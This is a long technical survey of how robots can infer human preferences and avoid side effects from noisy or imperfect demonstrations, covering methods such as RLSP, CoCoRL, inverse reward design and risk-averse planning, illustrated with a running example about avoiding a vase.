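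This answer is strongest for decisions such as what speech to allow on a platform, where the values repeatedly conflict, and weaker for side effects in a home. The detour adds 2 steps, so any weighting that values the vase at more than 2 steps favors taking it. The robot needs to ask only when reasonable weightings lead to different choices and the harm would be hard to undo. But if two people in the house disagree about the vase, asking them won't produce a single reward either.

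Spizzirri mainly objects to fixing values in advance and never revising them. A CIRL robot constantly revises its belief about θ, but it usually can't revise the list of possible θs or its model of the person, so it needs a way to detect when these are wrong.

### Noticing that no reward fits

Suppose a third route takes 9 steps and avoids both the vase and a patch of wet paint. The robot's θ covers steps and the vase but not paint. A man takes the 9-step route five times in a row. He is wasting 3 steps on each trip if he cares only about the vase, or 5 if he cares only about speed.

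For a robot with β fixed at 0.5, the first explanation fits less badly. Each trip multiplies the odds that the vase matters by about 3.2, and five trips multiply them by about 320. The robot becomes almost certain that the vase matters, although the man was only avoiding paint. If the robot also estimates β from the trips, the best fit is close to zero under either value of θ. The man then seems to be choosing at random, so the odds hardly change.

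*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to a robot arm that people push to correct its movement. Keeping probabilities for several objectives doesn't protect such a robot when all of them are wrong, because it assumes that one is right. The robot in the paper therefore estimates how relevant each correction is to the objectives it knows about. If a push isn't a good way of achieving any of them, the robot learns little from it. In a study with people and a real arm, this reduced unintended learning.

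Learning less from the trips prevents a false conclusion about the vase, but it doesn't keep the robot out of the paint. The man also chose the same route five times, which is unlikely for someone choosing at random among three. A low β and consistent behaviour together suggest that the robot's list of features is incomplete. The robot should then stop treating the trips as noise. It could follow the man's route for now, since he evidently accepts it, and ask him what he is avoiding so that somebody can add it to θ.

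The warning can come too late. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, the noisy-optimal model inferred high noise only on the last day, after it had assigned high probability to the wrong answer for several days. The woman with the box gives no warning at all, because her trips are all perfectly consistent with the vase being worthless. The robot would have to change what she knows, for instance by pointing at the vase before she picks up the box. If she then takes the detour, the most likely explanation is that she cared about the vase all along, although she might only be humouring the robot. Even this inference depends on the normative assumption that people's choices reflect their values better once they know what is in the way.

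## Inferring which side effects matter

Pointing at the vase helps only if somebody already suspects that vases matter. A real room also contains sockets, curtains and a half-finished jigsaw, and nobody will point at each of them. The robot needs a way to infer which changes people would mind, preferably before it makes them.

### Penalising all change

One approach, an *impact penalty*, uses no evidence about people. It subtracts from the robot's reward an amount that grows with the difference between the world and a baseline, such as the state the robot found it in. In the box example, the robot takes the detour as long as the penalty for a broken vase comes to more than 2 steps, even if its designer never thought about vases.

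This is an advantage when demonstrators are unreliable, because the woman who never notices the vase can only mislead a robot that learns from her trips.

The baseline and the measure of change are hard to choose. A robot that tries to keep everything as it was will also resist changes it did not cause. *Relative reachability* (2018) instead compares the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, and penalises changes that make other states harder to reach. The penalty is large for breaking a vase, which the robot cannot restore, and very small for moving a chair.

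No such formula contains information about which changes people want. *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls these penalties too "syntactic" and illustrates the problem with two conveyor belts. One carries a sushi roll that somebody has ordered, and the robot should leave it alone. The other carries a vase that is about to smash, and the robot should take it off the belt. It shouldn't then put the vase back to cancel out its own effect. The robot should treat the two cases differently because people like eating sushi and don't like broken vases.

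According to the post, an AI could learn from what usually happens in similar places, but this would probably make it far too conservative at first. An AI surgeon, for example, might hurt its patients to keep their pain after an operation at the usual level.

### Evidence in the state of a room

People have usually been living in a room before a robot arrives, so the state of the room partly reflects what they want. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is still intact, they have probably been walking around it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP).

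The robot sees a single state, s₀. It assumes that a person, Alice, acted for the previous T steps according to the maximum causal entropy model, so that she usually but not always chose well. If her reward parameters are θ, the probability of finding the room in this state is

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ)

where the sum runs over every sequence of states and actions that ends in s₀. The algorithm starts with a guess at θ and repeats four steps:

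1. Work out how someone with these parameters would behave.
2. Weight each history that ends in s₀ by its probability, given the current θ.
3. Treat each history as a demonstration, and calculate the change in θ that would make it more likely.
4. Average these changes using the weights, and adjust θ.

This is ordinary IRL applied to demonstrations that Alice might have given. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the reward for its own task.

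Suppose Alice has carried a box across the room three times, choosing her route separately each time, with β = 0.5. The vase would be intact only if she took the detour every time, so seeing it intact is as informative as watching all three trips. This observation multiplies the odds that the vase matters by about 49, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.98.

#### Tests against impact penalties

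Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds where the designer's reward left something out. They compared it with two impact penalties, one based on distance from the starting state and the other on relative reachability. The table shows which robots behaved as Alice wanted.

| Desired behaviour | Designer's reward only | Distance penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
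| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carry on collecting apples in a basket | No | No | No | Yes |
| Use a battery to keep the train running | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot with the distance penalty broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. The battery test makes the strongest case for learning preferences instead of penalising change. Alice had started with two batteries, only one was left, and the train was still running. RLSP inferred that she wanted it to run, so the robot used the other battery. Both penalties treated that as damage. (RLSP also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, since the evidence couldn't separate the two explanations, but here the mistake did no harm.)

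In the last test, the vase was nowhere near Alice's route. It would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence either way, and the robot walked over it. Without Alice's starting point, RLSP also considered routes that would have passed the vase, and the robot spared it. Designers shouldn't count on this result, because it was a lucky error based on trips Alice never made.

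The robot also has to assume a value for T, the length of time that Alice has been acting. If T is too small, the robot learns little and mostly follows the designer's reward. If T is too large, the robot still tends to learn correctly what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer seems more valued. But it underestimates how much Alice wants things done, since collecting only two apples in 100 steps suggests that she isn't very interested in apples.

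#### Rooms that non-experts leave behind

A person who acts noisily may break a vase they care about. If the robot finds the vase broken after three trips at β = 0.5, the probability that the vase matters falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If it finds the vase broken after 30 trips, the probability falls only to 0.30, because even someone who cares would have broken it by then 42% of the time. The robot can see that the vase broke, but not how often the person walked around it. If it had watched all 30 trips and seen 29 detours and one breakage, it would be almost certain that the vase mattered. The state of a room is easy to observe, but it is a poor substitute for recordings when the person is clumsy.

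The state of an environment can also reflect what people have failed to do. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that took the mess as Bob's preference would preserve it.

"Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past" introduces Deep RLSP, a version of RLSP for problems with too many possible histories to list. One neural network learns features by compressing recorded states, and others learn to predict the previous action and the previous state. The algorithm uses these predictions to simulate backwards from s₀, then simulates forwards from the earlier state it reaches, using the behaviour that the current θ predicts. It adjusts θ to make the two simulations match. If θ wrongly favours breaking vases, the forward simulation breaks the vase, while the backward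 simulation keeps it whole because it is intact in s₀.

Deep RLSP used a single state to teach a simulated two-legged robot to balance on its front leg, though the robot sometimes fell over. Deep RLSP did less well at running. When given 10 states from a robot running backwards, it scored 7,917, while a much simpler method that rewarded resemblance to those states scored 12,829.

Deep RLSP was tested on side effects only in the earlier grid worlds. It succeeded wherever the original algorithm had, but the researchers supplied the features by hand because they didn't expect the network to discover them. The method can infer difficult movements from very little data, but no test has shown that a robot can learn for itself that vases are worth tracking. It also assumes that one person shaped the environment, which is rarely true of a home.

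### Limits that demonstrators share

People who want different things often respect the same limits. Drivers take different routes at different speeds, but nearly all of them try not to crash. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which uses these shared limits to learn what is safe without working out what anybody wanted.

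A *constraint* here is a limit on an average cost, which is a weighted sum of features. The robot knows the features but not the weights or the limits. CoCoRL calculates each demonstrator's average feature totals and treats them as a point. It then takes the *convex hull* of these points, which contains every weighted average of them. Given a new task, the robot looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its own average feature totals inside the hull.

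Everything in the hull is safe if the demonstrations are. Suppose two people have average costs J₁ and J₂, both at or below a limit ξ. A policy that mixes their behaviour in proportions w and 1 − w has cost

wJ₁ + (1 − w)J₂ ≤ ξ

because an average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one. The same is true of every constraint at once, including those that nobody has thought of, provided that the features can express them. Lindner and colleagues also prove that the hull is the largest set with this guarantee. For any policy outside it, there is a possible set of constraints that allows all the demonstrations and forbids that policy.

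A household with cheap vases might tolerate a breakage on one trip in ten. One person always takes the detour, averaging 6 steps and no breakages. Another takes the short route on one trip in ten, averaging 5.8 steps and 0.1 breakages. The robot can safely use any mixture of the two. Including demonstrations from a third person who wanders and takes 9 steps does no harm either, because a robot that minimizes steps won't choose policies from that part of the hull. Demonstrators need to be nearly optimal, or at least varied, only if the robot is to find the best safe policy.

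This is the strongest case for learning from people who are bad at the task, but it requires all of them to be safe, however slow they are. Suppose the demonstrators include the woman from earlier, who broke the vase on one trip in three and averaged 5.33 steps. Her point is the fastest in the hull, so a robot optimizing for speed will copy her exactly and break vases more than three times as often as the household tolerates. Adding ninety-nine careful people wouldn't help, because more demonstrations can't shrink the hull. Under a Boltzmann model, the careful people would at least provide evidence against her slips. The theory behind CoCoRL includes a version with Boltzmann demonstrators, but they choose randomly only among policies that already satisfy the constraints.

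#### Why not infer a reward instead?

A constraint can't always be replaced with a penalty in the reward. Suppose a robot may use each of two doors at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to choose between them by tossing a coin. Any reward that makes the coin toss optimal must value the doors equally. But then always using the left door is also optimal, even though it breaks a constraint.

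In 10 × 10 grids with limits on how often the robot could visit certain squares, CoCoRL always found safe policies. None of the three rival IRL methods did, including one that was given each demonstrator's reward. In a driving simulation, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right at a junction and then drove straight on safely. It needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well, and the car stood still when CoCoRL couldn't find a policy inside the hull. The IRL methods usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. All the demonstrators were programs that obeyed the constraints, so the experiments didn't test learning from careless drivers.

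### Finding the limit from the safe side

Safe demonstrations don't show how much further people could safely have gone. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) starts from the idea that if a skilled person passed up some reward, a constraint must have stopped them.

The method first learns from the demonstrations how actions change the world. It then makes random changes to the demonstrator's actions and simulates the results for 24 steps. If a changed version would have earned more reward, including an estimate of the reward after those steps, the method treats it as unsafe. A neural network learns to separate these alternatives from the demonstrations. Another part of the training applies the same reasoning to very small changes, using the standard conditions for a constrained optimum.

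Zhang and colleagues prove that a better alternative must break a constraint if the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and the robot's models are exact. Otherwise the demonstrator could have switched to it and done better. With learned models this is only approximate, but in their five simulated robot tasks at least 92% of the selected alternatives did contain a violation. Compared with the main rival method, theirs reduced violations by between 35% and 97%, although the rival had also learned its constraint from recordings that included unsafe behaviour. (The final policies for both methods were trained partly on those recordings, so only the constraint came entirely from safe data.)

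The man who takes the 9-step route to avoid wet paint would be an ideal demonstrator for this method. The robot expects him to prefer a shorter route, so when he doesn't take one, it infers that something on the shorter routes is off limits. It can mark the place to avoid without having a feature for paint. But it would infer the same thing from someone who takes the 9-step route out of habit, and would then be needlessly cautious. The woman who breaks the vase would cause a more serious error, because the method treats everything in a demonstration as permitted, including breaking the vase.

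It also needs the task reward. When the researchers replaced the true reward with one learned from examples, violations rose on all five tasks, roughly doubling on one and increasing almost sixfold on another. A CIRL robot that knows only the penalty for each step would have to treat every other preference as a constraint.

#### Human demonstrations that are safe but not the best

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) tested a method called SafeQIL on recorded human demonstrations. SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate how closely a state resembles those in the demonstrations, then lowers the estimated value of actions in unfamiliar states. It doesn't try to identify the constraints, and the robot still receives the true reward for its task.

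They recorded 40 demonstrations by keyboard for each of four simulated tasks. None of the demonstrations broke a safety rule, but on three tasks they earned less reward than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignored safety. So the demonstrators were experts at staying safe but not always the best at the task. The table gives the average results.

| Task | Safety cost: standard | Safety cost: SafeQIL | Reward: human | Reward: SafeQIL |
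|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49 | 34 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Circle within a boundary | 392 | 29 | 24.3 | 27.1 |
| Press buttons | 299 | 70 | 14.1 | −3.8 |
| Push an object | 245 | 57 | 7.5 | −0.6 |

The safety cost fell on every task but stayed well above the human demonstrators' cost of zero. On the last two tasks, the robot had largely stopped doing the task.

In further tests on two of the tasks, results generally became worse with two, four or eight times as many demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so that the demonstrations showed conflicting actions in similar situations. If so, pooling demonstrations from many non-experts could be even harder, because habits vary more between people than within one person.

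### Care as evidence of severity

The cliff experiment by Hanslope and Aitchison showed that an expert's route can reveal a danger without revealing how severe it is. How carefully people move can reveal more about the severity. In the second version of the experiment, each move had a level of care c. The chance of losing control of the move was 2⁻ᶜ, and the penalty for the move rose steadily with c. Suppose that, for a single move beside the cliff, any loss of control means a fall with harm D and each level of care adds a penalty of 1. Going from level c − 1 to level c lowers the chance of a fall by 2⁻ᶜ, so it is worthwhile only if D is more than 2ᶜ. Each extra level of care therefore doubles the estimate of the harm: someone who stops at level 3 must put it between 8 and 16, while someone who stops at level 10 must put it between 1,024 and 2,048.

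Hanslope and Aitchison also made a version for human players, in which holding down a key longer made a move more reliable but lost the player more points. One of the researchers played it ten times. The inferred rewards varied a lot but captured how severe the fall was. This is weak evidence about ordinary users, since the player knew the game and its best strategy well.

A novice may move slowly everywhere because the controls are unfamiliar, so the robot should compare how carefully a person moves near the vase with how carefully the same person moves in an empty part of the room. From this comparison, the robot can learn only about dangers the person knows about, because someone carrying a box that blocks their view of the vase will walk past it at full speed.

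### Feedback on the robot's own behaviour

Feedback has an advantage over demonstrations because a person can object to a side effect that they would have caused themselves. Someone who overlooks a vase while carrying a box might still notice it if the robot were carrying the box. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) compares several ways to collect feedback, using a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it.

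The robot already has a reward for its task and learns a separate penalty for side effects. It puts the task first, but the user can allow *slack*, the amount of task reward the robot may give up to avoid side effects. To find the smallest slack that avoids them altogether, the robot plans once normally and once with all harmful actions removed, and takes the difference. In the box example this is 6 − 4 = 2 steps. If the user allows only 1 step, the robot breaks the vase however large a penalty it has learned.

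That could be disastrous with a severe side effect, and Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their method to harms that are undesirable but not catastrophic. In a CIRL game, the same reward covers both the harm and the steps, so a bad enough harm always outweighs the delay.

The robot can learn the penalty from any of these sources:

| Source | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answers | A person gives the penalty for a randomly chosen action | People can rarely give an exact number |
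| Approval | A person accepts or rejects a randomly chosen action | Single actions are hard to judge out of context |
| Corrections | A person watches, stops the robot and chooses a better action | Someone has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | The robot penalises its own planned action wherever the person acts differently | It learns nothing about places the person didn't visit |
| Exploration | The robot tries actions and receives the penalties | It has to cause the side effects |

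Approval can be strict, rejecting every side effect, or lenient, rejecting only severe ones. With strict approval, the robot doesn't learn which side effects are worse, and with lenient approval, it doesn't learn about the mild ones. In either case, the robot trains a model to predict penalties in situations it hasn't seen, so feedback about one patch of rug also applies to other patches.

The researchers tested these sources in simulations of pushing a box and driving through puddles near pedestrians. When the side effects were avoidable, learning from corrections took relatively few samples, because each correction gave the robot an acceptable action where it was about to take an unacceptable one. Exact answers and strict approval also reduced the damage considerably.

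Corrections look best for non-experts too. With demonstrations, the robot treats every difference between its plan and the person's behaviour as a sign of harm, so a clumsy person produces many false penalties. And if the woman takes the short route, as the robot planned to, it infers that the short route is harmless. To correct the robot, she only has to recognise the problem when she sees it. But the robot treats the lack of a correction as approval, so if she looks away as it reaches the vase, it learns that breaking the vase is fine.

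Exploration needs the least human effort, but in these experiments it used a simulator that returned the penalties. Whoever builds such a simulator must already know how much the vase matters. The same exploration in a real house would be unsafe. Saisubramanian and colleagues also suggest changing the environment instead of the robot, here by moving the vase.

### Using the sources together

A CIRL robot can use all of these sources together, because each can provide evidence about the same θ. RLSP simply adds the inferred reward to the task reward, and the two often conflict because the inferred reward favours leaving things as they are, while the task usually requires a change. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post, one of RLSP's creators says that this combination "isn't very principled" and that a setup like CIRL would be better.

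The robot's starting belief can include the useful part of an impact penalty, which is the assumption that irreversible changes probably matter. With this assumption, the robot will spare the vase that Alice never went near, even though the state of the room provides no evidence about it. Unlike a fixed penalty, the assumption can be revised when the robot sees evidence against it. For example, the battery Alice used is evidence that using batteries is welcome.

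Evidence from one source can also correct what the robot inferred from another. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that vases matter, then finds a broken vase after three trips by a noisy person with β = 0.5, which lowers the probability to 0.05. As it heads towards a second vase, the owner stops it. If people do this 90% of the time when they care about a vase and 10% of the time when they don't, the probability rises to 0.33. A robot acting on the mean of θ takes the detour once the probability reaches 0.2, so it would now avoid the vase. A robot that planned for the worst case would have taken the detour even at 0.05.

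## Choosing actions while the reward is uncertain

A robot that tracks its uncertainty about θ can still break the vase if it acts on the mean of θ. Suppose it watches someone make three trips, taking the detour once and breaking a vase twice. If the robot starts with even odds that the vase matters, the Boltzmann model lowers that probability, p, to about 0.002 if β = 0.5 and about 0.14 if β = 0.2. The robot takes the detour only if p is above 0.2, so it breaks the vase in both cases, even though in the second there is about a one in seven chance that the owner values it.

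If the belief that p = 0.14 is correct, the short route is the right choice. It reduces reward by 5.4 on average, compared with 6 for the detour, and the players in a CIRL game are supposed to maximise average reward. The penalty of 10 already covers everything the owner minds about losing the vase, including that nobody can mend it, so giving the loss extra weight would count it twice.

The better argument for caution is that the robot's belief may be wrong. Changing β from 0.5 to 0.2 makes p more than 60 times higher, and the robot may have no good way to tell which β is right. Always taking the detour protects against such errors, but in expectation it is worse than the direct route by 0.6 steps per trip at p = 0.14 and by about 2 steps at p = 0.002.

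### Planning for the worst case

The most cautious rule is to choose the policy with the best worst-case result over all the plausible rewards, regardless of their probabilities. The short route's penalty can reach 14 and the detour's never exceeds 6, so the robot takes the detour whatever p is.

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* applies this rule to rewards that are weighted sums of features. If w is the list of weights and μ(π) is the feature totals that a policy π can expect, the robot solves

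max over π of (min over w in P of w·μ(π))

P contains every w under which the demonstrator's reward is within ε of the best possible. The chosen policy may differ from the demonstrator's. In one example, the demonstrator takes a route worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while a second route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent with the demonstration, so the robot takes the second route, which guarantees 90.

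P usually contains infinitely many rewards, so the practical version of the algorithm plays a repeated game. In each round, one player finds the best policy for the rewards chosen so far, and an adversary finds the consistent reward that is worst for the policies chosen so far. Both add random noise. The average policy's worst-case performance approaches the best possible, with an error proportional to 1/√T after T rounds.

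In one test, the demonstrator moved around a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the robot then worked in a 50 × 50 grid that also had a fifth type. The robot avoided the fifth type completely and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the demonstrator. In another test, the robot balanced a pole on a cart between two unfamiliar blocks. After learning from a demonstrator who avoided the blue block, it stayed away from both. When it also learned from someone who had passed the yellow block, it moved further in the yellow block's direction, which shows that more demonstrations can remove needless caution.

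With non-expert demonstrators, the protection depends on ε, just as Kim and colleagues' method depends on its declared bounds. For the person who broke the vase twice in three trips, an ε below 5.3 would remove θ = 10 from the set, and the worst-case robot would then break the vase too.

Other planners approximate the plausible rewards by sampling from the robot's belief. At p = 0.002, a sample of 100 has only about a 20% chance of including θ = 10, so a robot that plans for the worst case in its sample would take the short route about four times out of five.

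### Worst compared with what?

Suppose the designer gives the robot θ for keeping the vase whole instead of deducting θ for breaking it. This adds the same amount to both routes, so it should make no difference. The rewards are now:

| | Vase is worthless | Vase matters | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Detour | −6 | 4 | −6 |

The worst-case robot now breaks the vase. A robot that acts on the mean reward would make the same choice as before, because the detour is still better by 8 if the vase matters and worse by 2 if it does not. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues identify this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) and conclude that a risk-averse robot needs a reference point for measuring rewards.

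One solution is to compare policies by their regret. The short route has a regret of 0 or 8 and the detour has a regret of 2 or 0, however the designer writes the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever minimises the worst-case loss over all rewards that fit the evidence. For planning, the loss is the regret. The evidence can include demonstrations by people who are known to fall short of optimal by at most a certain amount. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence. If this loss is too high, the robot needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

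This rule has an odd consequence in the box example. A robot that can choose at random does best by taking the short route on one trip in five, because its average regret is then 1.6 whether or not the vase matters. Always taking the detour risks a regret of 2. So the rule deliberately breaks the vase 20% of the time to save a fraction of a step. For irreversible harm, it would be better to make the robot choose a single route, in which case it takes the detour. (Lazzati and Metelli's efficient algorithm does not plan at all. It estimates how much better one given policy is than another.)

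### Variance and tail risk

Other rules make the robot more cautious as the danger becomes more likely. The simplest subtracts a penalty for variance:

average reward − k × variance of the reward

The variance here comes from the robot's uncertainty about θ. The detour has no variance, and the short route has a variance of 100p(1 − p). With k = 1, the robot takes the detour at p = 0.14 but not at p = 0.002. For the robot to take the detour at p = 0.002, k would have to be about 9.

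Variance is a crude measure of danger because it penalizes costs below the average as well as costs above it. Suppose the detour is blocked and the only other way across scrapes a wall, which always costs 15. The short route costs at most 14. But at p = 0.14 and k = 1, its average cost plus the variance penalty is about 17.5, so the robot scrapes the wall, even though the short route is better whatever the owner values.

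Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), a method from Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, considers only the bad surprises. It maximises

λ × average reward + (1 − λ) × CVaR

The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst few per cent of the robot's belief, such as the worst 5%. The robot acts on the mean when λ is 1 and on the CVaR alone when λ is 0. If λ is 0 and the CVaR covers the worst 5%, the robot takes the detour whenever p is above 0.01, instead of 0.2.

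The table compares the rules for the person who took the detour once and broke the vase twice. The first three rows use the original penalty for breaking the vase.

| Rule | β = 0.5 (p = 0.002) | β = 0.2 (p = 0.14) |
|---|---|---|
| Best average | Short route | Short route |
| Average minus variance, k = 1 | Short route | Detour |
| Best average over the worst 5% | Short route | Detour |
| Best worst case, original penalty | Detour | Detour |
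| Smallest worst-case regret, one route | Detour | Detour |

The variance and tail-risk rules are more reasonable than pure worst-case planning, but they offer less protection because they rely on p. A robot that wrongly assumes β = 0.5 breaks the vase under either rule. If it gives β = 0.2 and β = 0.5 equal starting probability, p is about 0.08 and both rules choose the detour. Accounting for uncertainty about the demonstrator can therefore matter as much as the choice of rule.

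#### How BROIL behaved

Brown, Niekum and Petrik first tested BROIL on a factory machine that needs expensive new parts as it ages. Leaving the machine alone costs little on average but has a small chance of costing a lot. The robot never replaced parts with λ = 1, while with λ = 0 it always replaced them when the machine was oldest and sometimes earlier. Intermediate values slightly lowered the average reward but greatly improved results in the worst cases.

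In the second test, the penalties for white and red squares were both unknown. The robot saw one demonstration, which stayed on white, and then had to plan from places the demonstrator had not visited. Even with λ = 0 it took a shortcut through a red square, because a long path over white squares might also have carried a high penalty. Another version of BROIL, which measured the robot's reward relative to the demonstrator's, avoided red completely at λ = 0. A high penalty on white squares would have lowered the demonstrator's reward too, so only red squares could make the robot do worse than the demonstrator.

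Measuring the robot against the demonstrator is much less attractive when the demonstrator is not an expert. In the box example with p = 0.14, a 5% tail and λ = 0, a robot using this version would copy the person exactly and break the vase on two trips in three. It would do so because copying guarantees that it does no worse than the person whatever the vase is worth, while any other mixture of routes would do worse than the person under one of the two values. With the version that uses the robot's own reward, the robot takes the detour every time.

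Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety. It can plan over thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended it to continuous movements and to environments whose dynamics the robot does not know in advance. BROIL needs a belief over rewards as input. Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 method for learning such beliefs in larger problems could supply one, though they leave robust planning to later work.

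### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers are demonstrators of a kind, and they make mistakes too. In *inverse reward design*, the robot treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned there)

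The reward on the right is what a robot following the written reward would earn in that environment, and β measures how skilled the designer is. This is the same Boltzmann model, applied to writing a reward instead of carrying a box.

Suppose the designer tests the robot in a storeroom without vases and writes a reward of −1 per step. Under inverse reward design, this reward provides no evidence about θ, because it works equally well in that storeroom whatever vases are worth. The robot therefore keeps its starting belief, and if that belief gives even odds, it takes the detour. A robot that took the reward literally would instead conclude that vases are worth nothing.

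Tests of the method used a grid called Lavaland. The designer's training map contained dirt, grass and a target, while 5% of the squares in the test map were lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no label for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. A robot that followed the written reward literally often drove through lava. Combining inverse reward design with worst-case planning made this much less common, but worked less well when the written reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

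A robot that is uncertain about lava will still drive straight across it if it acts on the average reward, because lava that is as likely to be good as bad has an average value of zero. The worst-case rule was therefore essential for keeping the robot out. It worked better when the robot took the worst reward separately at each step than when it took one worst reward for the whole trip, because a single sampled reward seldom gave every dangerous terrain a bad value at once. The best of three reference points was the average features of the designer's training map, which makes the robot favour what the designer had already planned for.

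The same caution would make the robot avoid a good but unfamiliar object, such as "a giant pot of gold". The study also used programmed designers whose errors fitted a simple model. A real designer who forgets vases even in environments that contain them would mislead this robot, just as the woman who never notices the vase does.

#### Asking the designer

In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, an active version of the method, the robot reduces its uncertainty by asking a human questions. It collects a batch of environments and chooses the question it expects to be most informative. Each question offers several possible reward functions, and for every environment in the batch the human picks the one that leads to the best behaviour. The robot updates its belief after each answer and plans cautiously in the meantime.

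In 12 × 12 grids, the basic version identified the true reward after six questions, each answered in five environments. With ten environments per batch, it needed one question. An earlier active method that used a single environment came close after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward, because one environment rarely reveals the importance of every feature. The batch method also worked when some features first appeared in later batches.

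Subtracting the variance with k = 1 balanced reward and certainty better than k = 100 or taking the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards. The more extreme settings kept the robot close to where it started while it was still uncertain, which the paper calls "blindness to success". A program that knew the true reward provided the answers. The paper acknowledges that people would find it hard to judge reward functions from lists of weights, and suggests showing them the resulting behaviour instead.

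#### Rewards that are only roughly right

Recent work drops the model of the designer and assumes only that the written reward is correlated with the true one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give the robot a reference policy, such as the behaviour of an existing system, and a number r for how closely the two rewards agree on the situations that this policy visits. The robot plans for the worst reward with that correlation. After rescaling the written reward so that the reference policy has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, this is equivalent to maximising

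r × W − √(1 − r²) × √(D − W²)

W is the average written reward that the new policy earns. D measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy, using the χ² divergence. If r is 1, the robot follows the written reward. As r falls, it needs a larger gain in written reward to justify departing from the reference policy.

In five simulated settings, including traffic control and pandemic policy, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that also penalised departures from a reference policy. It remained competitive on the true reward. In a test with language models, averaging several learned rewards without this kind of planning helped much less, so using several reward estimates does not by itself make a system cautious.

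The correlation places no limit on rewards in situations that the reference policy never visits, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad and the robot should avoid those situations. This helps if the reference policy comes from careful people, but it doesn't discourage the robot from breaking vases if the policy comes from someone who breaks them. Liu and colleagues also have no principled way to choose r, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result.

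*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also assumes that a learned reward will be imperfect, and treats uncertainty about the reward as a sign that it may be wrong. When the robot is confidently wrong, as it is about the woman who never notices the vase, there is no uncertainty to signal the error.

### Knowing when the demonstrations are enough

A robot that can measure how badly its policy might do can also judge whether it needs more demonstrations. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a limit on the loss in three steps:

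1. Draw many possible rewards from the robot's belief.
2. For each one, calculate how much the robot's policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward.
3. Sort the losses and find the value that, say, 95% of them fall below, adding a margin because the sample is limited.

The result is the *value at risk*. In 200 random grids with perfect demonstrations, the average bound was 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. The bounds were correct about 98% of the time. An older method that did not use the robot's belief would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the bound this method gave after one.

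The method also ranked three driving policies correctly after one demonstration of safe driving. A simpler bound that assumed the worst possible reward ranked the only safe policy last, behind one that tried to hit other cars. The safe policy preferred the right-hand lane while the demonstrator had used all three lanes, and the worst-case reward gave this difference the most weight.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the bound into a stopping rule. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when

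P(regret ≤ limit | demonstrations) ≥ 0.95

Here regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for acting at random. In a study with 11 people and two simulated tasks, the robot stopped after seeing demonstrations in about a quarter of the possible states. Two simpler stopping rules needed demonstrations in 45% to 69% of the states. Between 8% and 14% of people's demonstrations were suboptimal, even when they had designed the reward themselves. In simulations, the robot stopped too early less than 5% of the time as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

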